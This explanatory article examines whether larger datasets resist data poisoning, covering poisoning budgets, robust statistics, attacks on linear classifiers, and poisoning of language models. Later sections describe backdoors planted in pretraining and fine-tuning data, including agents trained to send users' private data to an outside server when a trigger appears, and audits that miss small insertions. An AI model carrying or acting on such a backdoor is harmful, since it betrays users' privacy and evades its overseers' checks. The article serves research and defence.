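# Dataset size and vulnerability to data poisoning

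## What data poisoning is and what a poisoning budget measures

Data poisoning is tampering with the examples a machine-learning model learns from. A spam filter, speech recogniser or chatbot learns its behaviour from its training data, so a person who can slip material into that data gains some influence over the behaviour. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the first known case as a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

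Whether a large dataset is safer from data poisoning than a small one depends on the kind of attack and on what stays constant as the dataset grows, which is easy to leave unstated. Many people consider large datasets safe and small ones vulnerable because they expect a little tampering to be lost among millions of honest examples.

### How tampered examples reach a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. For each training example the training program computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the model's output and the answer recorded in the data. Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all N examples z₁, …, z_N as small as possible:

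$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

This formula has no term for who supplied an example. Suppose forty photographs in a road-sign dataset show stop signs but are labelled "speed limit". Training will adjust the parameters to fit those forty too, as far as fitting the other photographs allows.

Machine learning systems are often designed to take in data from outsiders. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who put corrupted files on the web for a crawler to collect, and others who send their material directly to a system that learns from its users. The datasets are usually too large to check by hand. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) mentions one dataset of about 9 million images and another of 233 million product records, both scraped from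 sources that often can't be identified.

An attacker with access to the training data can add new examples, alter existing ones, or change only their labels. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call this last method a label flip. They contrast it with "clean-label" poisoning, where the labels stay correct and the changes to the images are too slight for a human checker to notice. A poisoned example is any training example that an attacker has added or changed in one of these ways, and the rest are clean.

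The formal statement is short. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) the attacker adds a set of poisoned points D_p to the clean data D, and the learner, unaware of this, minimises its loss on the two together. A careful attacker works backwards from the result:

$$\min_{D_p}\ A\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta;\,D\cup D_p)$$

Here L is the learner's loss and A measures how far the trained model falls short of what the attacker wanted. Goldblum and colleagues treat all poisoning as a nested problem like this one, and treat the methods that need less computation as approximate solutions to it. This matters for any discussion of size because a few well-chosen poisoned examples may have more effect than many crude ones.

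### What attackers are after

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's accuracy in general. Spam filters were an early victim: NIST describes an attack in which training messages marked as spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail too. A targeted attack changes the output on one chosen input or a narrow group of inputs. Goldblum and colleagues cite one against speech recognition that altered how the system classified one particular person saying one particular digit. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or a circumstance. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. (Names vary. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses "untargeted" and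 "availability" attack for the indiscriminate kind.)

These aims require different amounts of tampering. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that an indiscriminate attack has to change predictions across a considerable part of the data, which takes substantial changes to the model, while a targeted attack needs less control over the training set. A general loss of accuracy is also easier to notice because it shows up in the ordinary performance figures, whereas a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger.

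Researchers usually score targeted attacks and backdoors by attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, they measure this rate across many test inputs that contain the trigger. A targeted attack on one photograph has only one test input, so they repeat the attack with different targets and report how often it worked. Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly ran 100 trials. For indiscriminate attacks, the natural measure is the accuracy the model loses on clean test data.

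### Three ways to scale a budget

The poisoning budget is the limit on what the attacker can tamper with. Researchers commonly express it as the poison count k, which is the number of poisoned examples, or as the poisoning rate ε = k/N, which is their share of the N examples in the dataset.

When the dataset size N is fixed, the number of poisoned examples and their fraction of the dataset carry the same information. Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images from 50 to 250 in a dataset of 2,500, and the success rate of one attack, which had full knowledge of the victim's feature extractor, rose from 23% to 93%. This experiment can't distinguish the effect of adding 200 poisoned images from the effect of raising the poisoned fraction from 2% to 10%. Separating the two requires changing N, and it then matters whether the experimenter holds the count or the fraction constant.

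| Dataset size N | 10 poisoned examples, as a rate | 1% poisoned, as a count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 100,000 |

The middle column fixes k, which is the relevant case for dilution, or whether a few poisoned examples lose their effect as clean data is added. The right-hand column fixes ε, so the amount of poisoned data grows in proportion to the dataset. In the last row, the attacker in this column produces ten thousand times as much poisoned data as an attacker with ten examples.

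A real attacker is limited by money, time and access rather than by a fixed count or rate of poisoned examples. If every poisoned example costs the same to place, a fixed amount of money buys a fixed count. But a larger crawl may also include more pages the attacker already controls, in which case the same spending yields a larger count. The security survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) quotes a price of about $60 for 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. Other collections are harder to get into. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten everyday categories and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. They note that even an attacker who poisoned a tenth of one category would control only 0.01% of a dataset with a thousand categories.

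The same group tested whether a given poisoning rate is equally dangerous at different dataset sizes. They kept 1% of the images poisoned and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. One backdoor attack's success rate rose from about 6% to 92%, and two other attacks rose from 46% to 78% and from 26% to 53%. A targeted attack fell from 100% to 26%, even though the attacker had a hundred times as many poisoned images. The attacks used different experimental set-ups, so their success rates can't be compared with one another. The margins of error run to several percentage points, but these changes are too large to be noise. Readers therefore need the dataset size as well as the poisoning rate to judge the threat.

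### The dilution assumption

Splitting the average loss into its clean and poisoned parts shows where the belief in large datasets comes from:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;z_i)=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and poisoned examples. With k fixed, ε shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the loss that training minimises becomes almost exactly L_clean. The strongest form of the dilution assumption is that every attack has a poisoning rate below which it does no appreciable harm. If so, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to N, and any fixed number becomes harmless once the dataset is large enough.

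It is reasonable to expect a tiny fraction of poisoned examples to have little effect. Ten poisoned examples among 10 million carry a millionth of the weight. If they are mislabelled stop signs, correctly labelled ones far outnumber them, and any change of parameters that fits the ten better raises the loss on the rest. Differentially private training, which developers use to keep a model from memorising individual records, even enforces a limit on how far a small number of altered examples can change the result. Goldblum and colleagues list some resistance to poisoning among its effects.

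Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier work on pretraining, the first training of a language model on a huge text corpus, assumed an attacker could poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, in one case 0.1%, whatever the size of the model. Larger models need more text, roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) for each parameter. For a model with 600 million parameters, 0.1% of the corpus is 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used for their poison. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it is about 155,000 documents. If an attack's success depends on the percentage poisoned, increasing the size of the model is enough to make the attack impractical for most people.

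Even when a poisoned example has a tiny share of the loss, the equation doesn't guarantee that its effect is tiny. The effect is tiny only if the clean data push the other way, as they do for mislabelled stop signs.

### Where the assumption entered practice

Research on data poisoning usually states an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this "the standard budget measure" and consider it useless for comparing attacks. Cinà and colleagues define the attacker's capability the same way, and their table of some 45 attacks on image classifiers groups budgets into up to 10%, up to 30%, and more, with no column for counts. The convention probably comes from indiscriminate attacks, where a rate is the obvious unit. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, for example, examines how an attacker who controls 1% of the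 data might add ten percentage points to the test error. The convention then carried over to quite different attacks. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on systems that detect objects in video. The attack's success levels off once the poisoning rate passes 0.9%, and the paper offers that figure as the threshold for an effective backdoor. A reader with a dataset ten times as large cannot tell from this figure whether an effective backdoor would take the same percentage of poisoned images or the same number.

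Reporting a poisoning budget as a percentage obscures whether larger datasets dilute the risk, though it doesn't imply a belief that they do. For language models, that belief was explicit enough for others to identify it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* attributes to previous work the assumption that attackers must poison a certain percentage of the data to succeed. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the International AI Safety Report likewise presents recent results as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk.

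*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove to an outside auditor which data went into a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly produced it, and retrains only the parts of the run that look suspicious. Repeating the whole run would settle the matter, but it would take as much compute as the original. The new tests add about 1.3% to the original compute, because they sample one example in a hundred.

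Because the audit uses little compute, it will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few examples, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. They give priority to catching changes to "a substantial fraction" of the data. In their trials on a small language model, the smallest secret addition was 5% extra data in one of 18 stretches of training, or roughly 25 million tokens. That is almost sixty times the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues later used to install a backdoor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal by Shavit alone, similarly counts a falsified training record as fake only if it is "substantially different" from the true one, beyond a set number of inserted or deleted examples or a set change in the training settings.

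Neither design implies that small changes are harmless. Choi and colleagues set small changes aside because of the resources needed to find them. They say that an auditor may want to detect backdoors, but that their method cannot yet do so. Anyone who takes a passed audit to mean that no poison worth worrying about got through is making the dilution assumption themselves.

The assumption offers no reassurance when ε, the poisoned share of the data, is large. This can happen in a small dataset, where even ten poisoned examples can be a sizeable share. It also happens in a dataset of any size when an attacker controls a large part of the data, as in the attacks that Cinà and colleagues classify as poisoning more than 30% of it.

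Backdoors are the less obvious exception, because they can work even when ε is tiny. Clean data seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so a model can fit millions of clean examples almost perfectly and still do what the attacker planted when the trigger appears. The success of some poisoning attacks does depend on the percentage of poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found this for an attack on fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

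## How averaging limits the effect of a few bad examples

Dilution works where training averages over its examples and no single example can pull the average very far. The simplest case is the average itself. Suppose a shop publishes the mean of N customer ratings, each between 0 and 1, and the honest ratings have mean m. An attacker takes over a share ε of them, picked at random, and sets each one to 1. The untouched ratings still average m, so the published mean becomes

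$$(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon\cdot 1=m+\varepsilon(1-m)$$

The shift is ε(1−m), and since no rating can exceed 1, the attacker cannot raise the mean further with the same ratings. (Someone who can choose which ratings to overwrite will pick the lowest, and can get a shift of up to ε.)

Even the mean of only honest ratings is inexact, because a different set of customers would have produced a slightly different mean. The typical size of that difference, called the sampling error, is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √N. If half the customers give 0 and half give 1, m and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

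| Dataset size N | Poisoned ratings | Shift of the mean | Sampling error | Shift relative to sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 5 (0.005%) | 0.000025 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 16 |

If a shop collects 100 ratings and five are fake, the fakes shift the mean by 0.025, which is less than the sampling error. Five fakes among 100,000 ratings have almost no effect. But if 5% of the 100,000 are fake, the mean again shifts by 0.025, which is now about 16 times the sampling error. Collecting more ratings reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the bias if the percentage of fakes stays the same.

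For a fixed number of fake ratings, the shift in the average shrinks as 1/N, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N. To keep the shift as large as the sampling error in this example, the attacker needs √N fake ratings, which is 10 among 100 and about 316 among 100,000. The attacker needs more fake ratings as the dataset grows, but their share of the data falls from 10% to 0.3%.

### Values without a ceiling

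All of this depended on values being capped at 1. In an uncapped dataset of 100,000 adult heights, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, one record of 10 million centimetres raises the mean by about a metre. A record of 100 million centimetres would do the same in a dataset ten times as large. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) makes the general point that a single outlier can ruin a mean completely, which holds at any N.

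The median, the middle value when the records stand in order, is much harder to move. Overwriting one height with 10 million shifts it by at most one place in the order. An attacker who overwrites 5% of the records can push it from the 50th percentile of the honest heights to the 55th, or about 1.3 cm if the heights follow a bell curve. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, give the general form for bell-curve data with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

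$$|\text{median}-\mu|\ \le\ c\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\varepsilon\right)$$

The inequality holds with probability at least 1−δ when ε is small and N is not tiny, and c is a fixed constant. Collecting more heights shrinks the first term, but the second shrinks only if the poisoned share also falls. Switching to the median therefore restores the dilution of a fixed number of poisoned heights as the dataset grows, but it does not protect against a fixed poisoned share.

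The ordinary mean may be good enough when the data are bounded. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) covers data made up of proportions that add to one, and finds that the ordinary mean attains the best possible rate of error under contamination.

### One example's effect on a fitted model

A trained model has many parameters rather than one average, but much of the same reasoning carries over. Statisticians estimate the effect of a single example with an influence function, which approximates how the fitted parameters θ̂ would change without it. In the notation of Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, dropping example i changes the parameters by roughly

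$$H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z_i)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on the parameters. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how steeply that loss rises when the parameters move away from their best values. Because H is a sum over all N examples, it grows roughly in proportion to N, so the effect of one example shrinks as 1/N. For a simple mean m, H is N and the formula gives (m − x_i)/N, which is almost exactly how much the mean changes when one value x_i is removed.

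The approximation does not account for the change in H when the example is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this in regression models by dividing by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fit depends on that example alone. An email has high leverage if it contains a word that appears in no other email, because no other email determines that word's weight.

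In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters d, so the average leverage is d/N. With 100 parameters and a million examples, the average is 0.0001 and the simple formula needs almost no correction. With 900 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 0.9, and a typical example has ten times the effect that the simple formula predicts. Dilution in fitted models therefore depends on the number of examples per parameter as well as on N.

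Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction by training logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs, on image, text and audio data. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the real change with the predicted one. The uncorrected formula typically predicted too small a change, while the corrected one came close. When they shrank a dataset of 40,000 film reviews, the uncorrected formula became less accurate as the number of reviews approached the number of features. It also understated the effect of adding one photograph of a car labelled "truck" to the training data.

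A small change in the parameters may still have a large effect if the result was close. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by fitting a form of logistic regression to people's votes between pairs of answers. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. No attacker was involved, and the scores need not have moved much, because the ranking's sensitivity depended on the gap between the models. Votes added by an attacker would enter the same formula, and Huang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that changed the top rankings with a few hundred votes.

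### Which part of the error more data removes

Statisticians have worked out how well anyone can do when part of the data is poisoned, at least for estimating the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points in d dimensions. If the cloud has standard deviation 1 in every direction, the error of the best estimator is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\varepsilon$$

as Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy prove, up to constant factors and for small ε. The first term is ordinary sampling error. More data removes it, and more dimensions increase it. The second term is the price of the poison, and N does not appear in it.

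Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no amount of data reduces the second term. Two Gaussian distributions whose centres lie about ε apart overlap heavily. An attacker who supplies a share ε of the data can therefore add to each what it lacks compared with the other, so that both produce the same mixture. Even with infinitely many points from that mixture, an analyst could not tell which distribution the honest data came from.

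If the count k of poisoned points is fixed instead, ε equals k/N and falls faster than √(d/N) as the dataset grows. The poison does not change the order of the error as long as k stays below roughly √(dN). In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, that threshold is 1,000 poisoned points among 10,000 (10%), or 10,000 among a million (1%). A larger dataset therefore tolerates more poisoned points, although they make up a smaller share of it.

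A more exact result came in October 2026. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, show that the best achievable squared error, again with standard deviation 1, is of the order of the larger of two quantities:

$$\frac{d}{N(1-2\varepsilon)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon^2\log\frac{e}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If k of N data points are poisoned, the poisoning rate ε is k/N, and N(1−2ε) equals N−2k. The poisoned points therefore raise the sampling error about as much as throwing away 2k honest points would. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this is like losing 2% of the data, which hardly matters. The sampling error grows without limit as ε approaches one half, and beyond that nobody can identify the centre.

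These are the best possible errors, but simple methods don't achieve them in many dimensions. The obvious way to extend the median is to take it separately in each coordinate. Each coordinate may then be off by about ε, and across d coordinates these errors can combine into a total error of about ε√d. With 1% of the data poisoned and 10,000 dimensions, the total error can be about 1, compared with about 0.01 for the best estimator.

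Checking points one at a time for outliers doesn't solve the problem either. In d dimensions, an honest point typically lies about √d from the centre, because small deviations in every coordinate add up. Poisoned points at the same distance look normal individually, but if they all lie in the same direction, they shift the mean by ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane describe filters that detect such points as a group by finding the direction in which the data vary more than they should, removing or down-weighting the points responsible, and repeating. This reduces the error to about ε√log(1/ε), which at 1% poison is roughly twice the ideal, ignoring constants. The known estimators that avoid the logarithmic factor take time exponential in d.

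### How many parameters a model can safely have

Training a regression model means repeatedly averaging gradients, so it has these difficulties too. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, begins with linear and logistic regression without any defence. Training stops where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Hoang proves that, for any parameters the attacker chooses, there is a single possible example whose gradient at those parameters exactly cancels the sum of the honest gradients. Adding that example to the dataset makes the attacker's parameters the best fit, however many honest examples there are.

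Like the 10-million-centimetre record, the one example has to outweigh all the clean ones combined, so its features must be allowed to take extreme values. Limiting the permitted inputs, for instance to pixel values between 0 and 255, prevents a single example from taking total control in this way.

Developers can also limit the gradients themselves. The clipped mean shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging. The geometric median replaces the average with the point whose total distance to all the gradients is smallest. With either defence in place, H honest examples and P poisoned ones, Hoang proves that the attacker can still make any chosen parameters a stopping point of training once the number of parameters D satisfies

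$$D\ \ge\ 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

The reason is that in D dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, with only about 1/√D of its length pointing that way. Honest gradients scatter widely, so they mostly cancel out. Once the defence has cut them to the same length, H of them add up to something of the order of H/√D. P poisoned gradients can all point the same way and add up to P, which is larger when P exceeds H/√D, or equivalently when D exceeds H²/P². The factor of 169 comes from the details of the proof.

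The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The features of honest examples must be equally likely to point in any direction, which real data seldom are.
- The attacker must have a free choice of features as well as labels. By Hoang's reckoning, changing labels alone is √D times less harmful.
- D must be at least 1,024, and H at least 6,272 · D · ln D.

The last condition is severe. At about 1% poison, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters, and the condition then requires about 150 billion honest examples. A variant of the proof drops this condition but requires at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned examples instead. The theorem also shows only that training would stay at the attacker's parameters after reaching them, not that it would reach them.

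Hoang's experiments suggest that poisoning can do damage well before the proof's conditions are met. In a simulated linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two poisoned ones seriously damaged models with many parameters, despite a defence that discards the most extreme values in each coordinate. However, the simulated attacker submitted gradients directly, which is equivalent to planting data only if feature values can be arbitrarily large. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with poisoning at 1% or less, adding parameters first improved the classifier and then made it much worse.

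Under the formula, the safe number of parameters rises with the square of H if P is fixed, so dilution works very well. If the poisoned share is fixed instead, adding data does not change the safe number. Developers often enlarge the model together with the dataset, which removes part of the benefit. With a hundred times the data and parameters, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples, which is a tenth of the former share. Hoang has only informal arguments that any of this extends to neural networks.

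### Attacks on linear classifiers

Older experiments show roughly how much damage a fixed share of poison does in practice. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, first published in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked linear support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with a flat boundary, by adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. On 4,137 emails from Enron, about 124 poisoned emails raised the spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. On 25,000 film reviews, 750 poisoned reviews raised the error from 12% to 29%. The error rose only slightly less on the reviews, although that dataset was six times as large, but the two datasets differ in more than size.

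The attacks worked against each of five filters that discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The poisoned examples were close together in a few places, which made them look normal. The attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data, the training procedure and the test emails. Without the test emails, the best attack still reached 19% on Enron.

Capping each example's influence may not be enough to protect a model. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, reduces the effect that any single example can have, but Koh and his co-authors found that more of it generally made the poisoned spam filter worse when the defender was screening out emails far from the centre of their class. Their explanation is that a more constrained model cannot fit both the poisoned and the clean examples, so it fits the clean ones less well. They note that other researchers found the opposite in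 experiments with few training images relative to the number of features.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) helped explain why poisoning does much more damage on some datasets than on others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the strongest known attacks on several datasets, with 3% poison and no defence. The error of a support vector machine rose by 2.7 percentage points in telling handwritten sixes from nines, by 3.2 points on census records, and by 31.9 points on the Enron emails.

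They trace the difference mainly to two properties of the data. The first is how far apart the classes are. In the direction that the classifier uses, the average six and the average nine are almost seven standard deviations apart, while the average spam and legitimate email are only 1.2 apart. The second is how extreme a poisoned example may be. The permitted range in that direction is about four times the distance between the classes for the digits and about a hundred times for Enron. A pixel has a maximum brightness, whereas an email can repeat a word many times. Filtering the Enron data narrowed the range but lowered the error under attack only moderately, from 34.8% to 28.8%.

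More recent work on logistic regression shows the same unevenness. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and let the attacker choose the features of the added examples but not their labels. Poison amounting to 5% of the training set reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on breast-cancer biopsies, 13.2 points on banknotes and 26 points on spam. The training sets held roughly 205, 412 and 1,380 examples respectively, so the largest set lost the most accuracy. The search method is not guaranteed to find the strongest attack, so the worst-case loss could be higher. Costa and colleagues decline to draw a general rule about which datasets are vulnerable.

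None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while the dataset grew. For that case there is a bound from Suya and colleagues that needs only a short argument. Let θ_c be the classifier trained on clean data, θ_p the one trained on clean and poisoned data together, and ℓ_max the largest loss that θ_c can have on any permitted example. Then

$$\text{error}(\theta_p)\ \le\ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_p)+\varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}(\theta_p)\ \le\ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_c)+\varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}(\theta_c)\ \le\ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_c)+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max}$$

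The first step holds because every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1 in a support vector machine and no loss is negative. The second holds because training chose θ_p to make the combined loss as small as possible, so θ_c cannot do better on it. The third replaces the poison's actual loss with the largest one possible. (Here ε is the poison relative to the clean data, which is nearly the same as its share of the total when both are small.)

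If the share of poisoned examples is fixed, the last term stays the same as the dataset grows. Suya and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the damage from the best possible attack settles at a level that depends on the share and the kind of data. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed instead, the term shrinks towards zero. For example, if the Enron dataset were a hundred times larger but otherwise alike, the same 124 poisoned emails would contribute a hundredth as much to the bound.

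However, the bound applies to error averaged over all inputs. If a classifier mislabels every message from one sender, and that sender accounts for one message in ten thousand, the average error rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

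## Small datasets and rare subjects within large ones

An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples would prefer a small dataset, because the poisoned examples make up a larger share of it and there are fewer clean ones to counteract them. If a set of 500 road-sign photographs includes a dozen correctly labelled stop signs, ten mislabelled ones are nearly as numerous. And if the dataset is barely large enough for the model to learn its task, it has no extra clean examples to offset the poisoned ones.

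Attacks on small datasets are also harder to detect. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points with 100 held-out examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. The smaller test would probably miss an attack that lowers accuracy by two points.

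These arguments hold for a fixed number of poisoned examples. They are much less informative about an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, and they don't specify which data to count.

### Fine-tuning sets

Language models are trained on small datasets mainly during fine-tuning. The huge pretraining corpus offers little protection at this stage, because the fine-tuning loss averages over only the fine-tuning set. If 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, they make up 10% of the examples in that average, however much text the model was pretrained on.

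*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed how little data can undo earlier training. OpenAI had trained its chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, and had published examples of prompts that its safety training handled well. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to those prompts. These examples made up the whole fine-tuning set, however, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a small poisoned share.

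In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools or browsing websites. Developers often fine-tune agents on recordings of another model doing such tasks. The researchers added poisoned recordings that taught the agent to send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

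| Fine-tuning set | Poisoned examples | Share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tool-use recordings | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 4,000 tool-use recordings | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 4,000 tool-use recordings | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| 45,000 web-browsing steps | 225 | 0.5% | above zero |
| 45,000 web-browsing steps | 454 | 1% | 99% |

The smaller set was more vulnerable by number of poisoned examples but less vulnerable by their share of the data. Attacks with 100 poisoned examples almost always succeeded on the smaller set, while attacks on the larger set needed 225 to succeed at all. Poisoning 1% of the data had no effect on the smaller set but almost always worked on the larger one. The two sets involved different tasks and triggers, so size alone may not explain the gap. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by varying the amount of clean data in fine-tuning runs, and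 found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

The attack's success rate jumped from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 poisoned recordings, but that threshold depends on the model and the trigger as well as the dataset. With 200 poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the web-browsing set, with 5% of the examples poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary text worked 98% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8% of the time.

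Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the attack, because the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones. A slight loss of ability would have been hard to detect anyway, since the tool-use test had only 115 tasks and a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, even with three runs of each task.

### The same share at different sizes

If an attacker poisons a fixed share of the data, a smaller dataset has fewer poisoned examples as well as fewer clean ones. One per cent of 500 images is five, which may be too few for a model to learn anything from. A smaller dataset is then easier to poison only if the resistance from clean data falls faster than the effect of the poisoned examples.

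When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept 1% of the images poisoned, three attacks grew stronger with a larger training set and one weakened. One backdoor attack succeeded at most 10% of the time with training sets of up to 20,000 images, then 30% of the time at 30,000 images, 68% at 40,000 and 92% at the largest size. This pattern suggests that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned images, somewhere between 200 and 400 in this set-up, more than it suggests an effect of their share. The attack that weakened, which targeted a single photograph, still succeeded 76% of the time with 200 poisoned images, and most of its decline came with larger training sets. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

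When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with all four attacks in the same set-up, in which only the model's last layer learned from the poisoned data, the trends mostly disappeared. The backdoor that had reached 92% never got above 5%. The attack on a single photograph peaked at 33% with 2,500 images and fell to 4% with 50,000. Dataset size clearly affects these attacks, but the direction of the effect depends on the attack and the training procedure.

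Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, studied attacks that push a classifier towards labelling every image as one chosen class, such as "airplane". They took an already trained classifier with an error of about 19% and trained it further on 100, 500 or 1,000 images, some of them poisoned. A simple attack mislabelled images, and a stronger one also altered them to increase their effect. The table shows the results with half of the images poisoned.

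| Images | Poisoned images | Error after simple attack | Error after stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 19.0% | 22.3% |
| 500 | 250 | 22.4% | 70.2% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30.1% | 55.4% |

The simple attack had almost no effect on the smallest set, even when half the data was poisoned. The stronger attack also had little effect there. It did the most damage on the middle set, although with 10% of the data poisoned it worked best on the largest. Another version, meant to reduce accuracy only on trucks, lowered it by 5 percentage points with 100 images, 24 with 500 and 51 with 1,000.

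The training schedule probably explains part of this. Zhao and Lao ran through each set 20 times in batches of up to 128 images, and training adjusts the parameters once per batch. A set of 100 images therefore produced 20 adjustments, and a set of 1,000 about 160. The step size was also very small, so the smallest set hardly changed the model. Training longer on the 100 images might have made them much more dangerous.

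In a separate trial, further training on a single poisoned image raised the error to 55%, while training on 500 copies of that image raised it only to 41%. Adding more poisoned examples therefore helps an attacker partly because the examples can differ from one another.

### Which clean data count

Total size can also mislead because a very large dataset may contain very little about a particular subject. Suppose a dataset of 100 million examples has 500 about a rare medicine, and an attacker adds 50 false ones. The false examples make up 0.00005% of the dataset but about 9% of the examples about the medicine.

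The calculation is simple if the model's answer about the medicine is a single number v that no other data affect. Let m clean examples give the value a, let k poisoned ones give the value b, and let R be the total loss on everything else. With squared error, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[m\,(v-a)^2+k\,(v-b)^2+R\Big]$$

Because R does not depend on v, the minimum lies at

$$v=\frac{ma+kb}{m+k}=a+\frac{k}{m+k}\,(b-a)$$

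N has dropped out. The 50 false examples move the answer 9% of the way from a to b, whether the rest of the dataset has a thousand examples or a hundred billion. (If the model has to choose between two answers instead of averaging them, the majority wins, and the attacker needs more than 500.) Enlarging the dataset helps only if it brings in more about the medicine:

| Dataset | Clean examples on the medicine | Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned share of examples on the medicine |
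|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500 | 0.00005% | 9.1% |
| 1 billion, with the new data on other subjects | 500 | 0.000005% | 9.1% |
| 1 billion, with ten times as much on every subject | 5,000 | 0.000005% | 1.0% |

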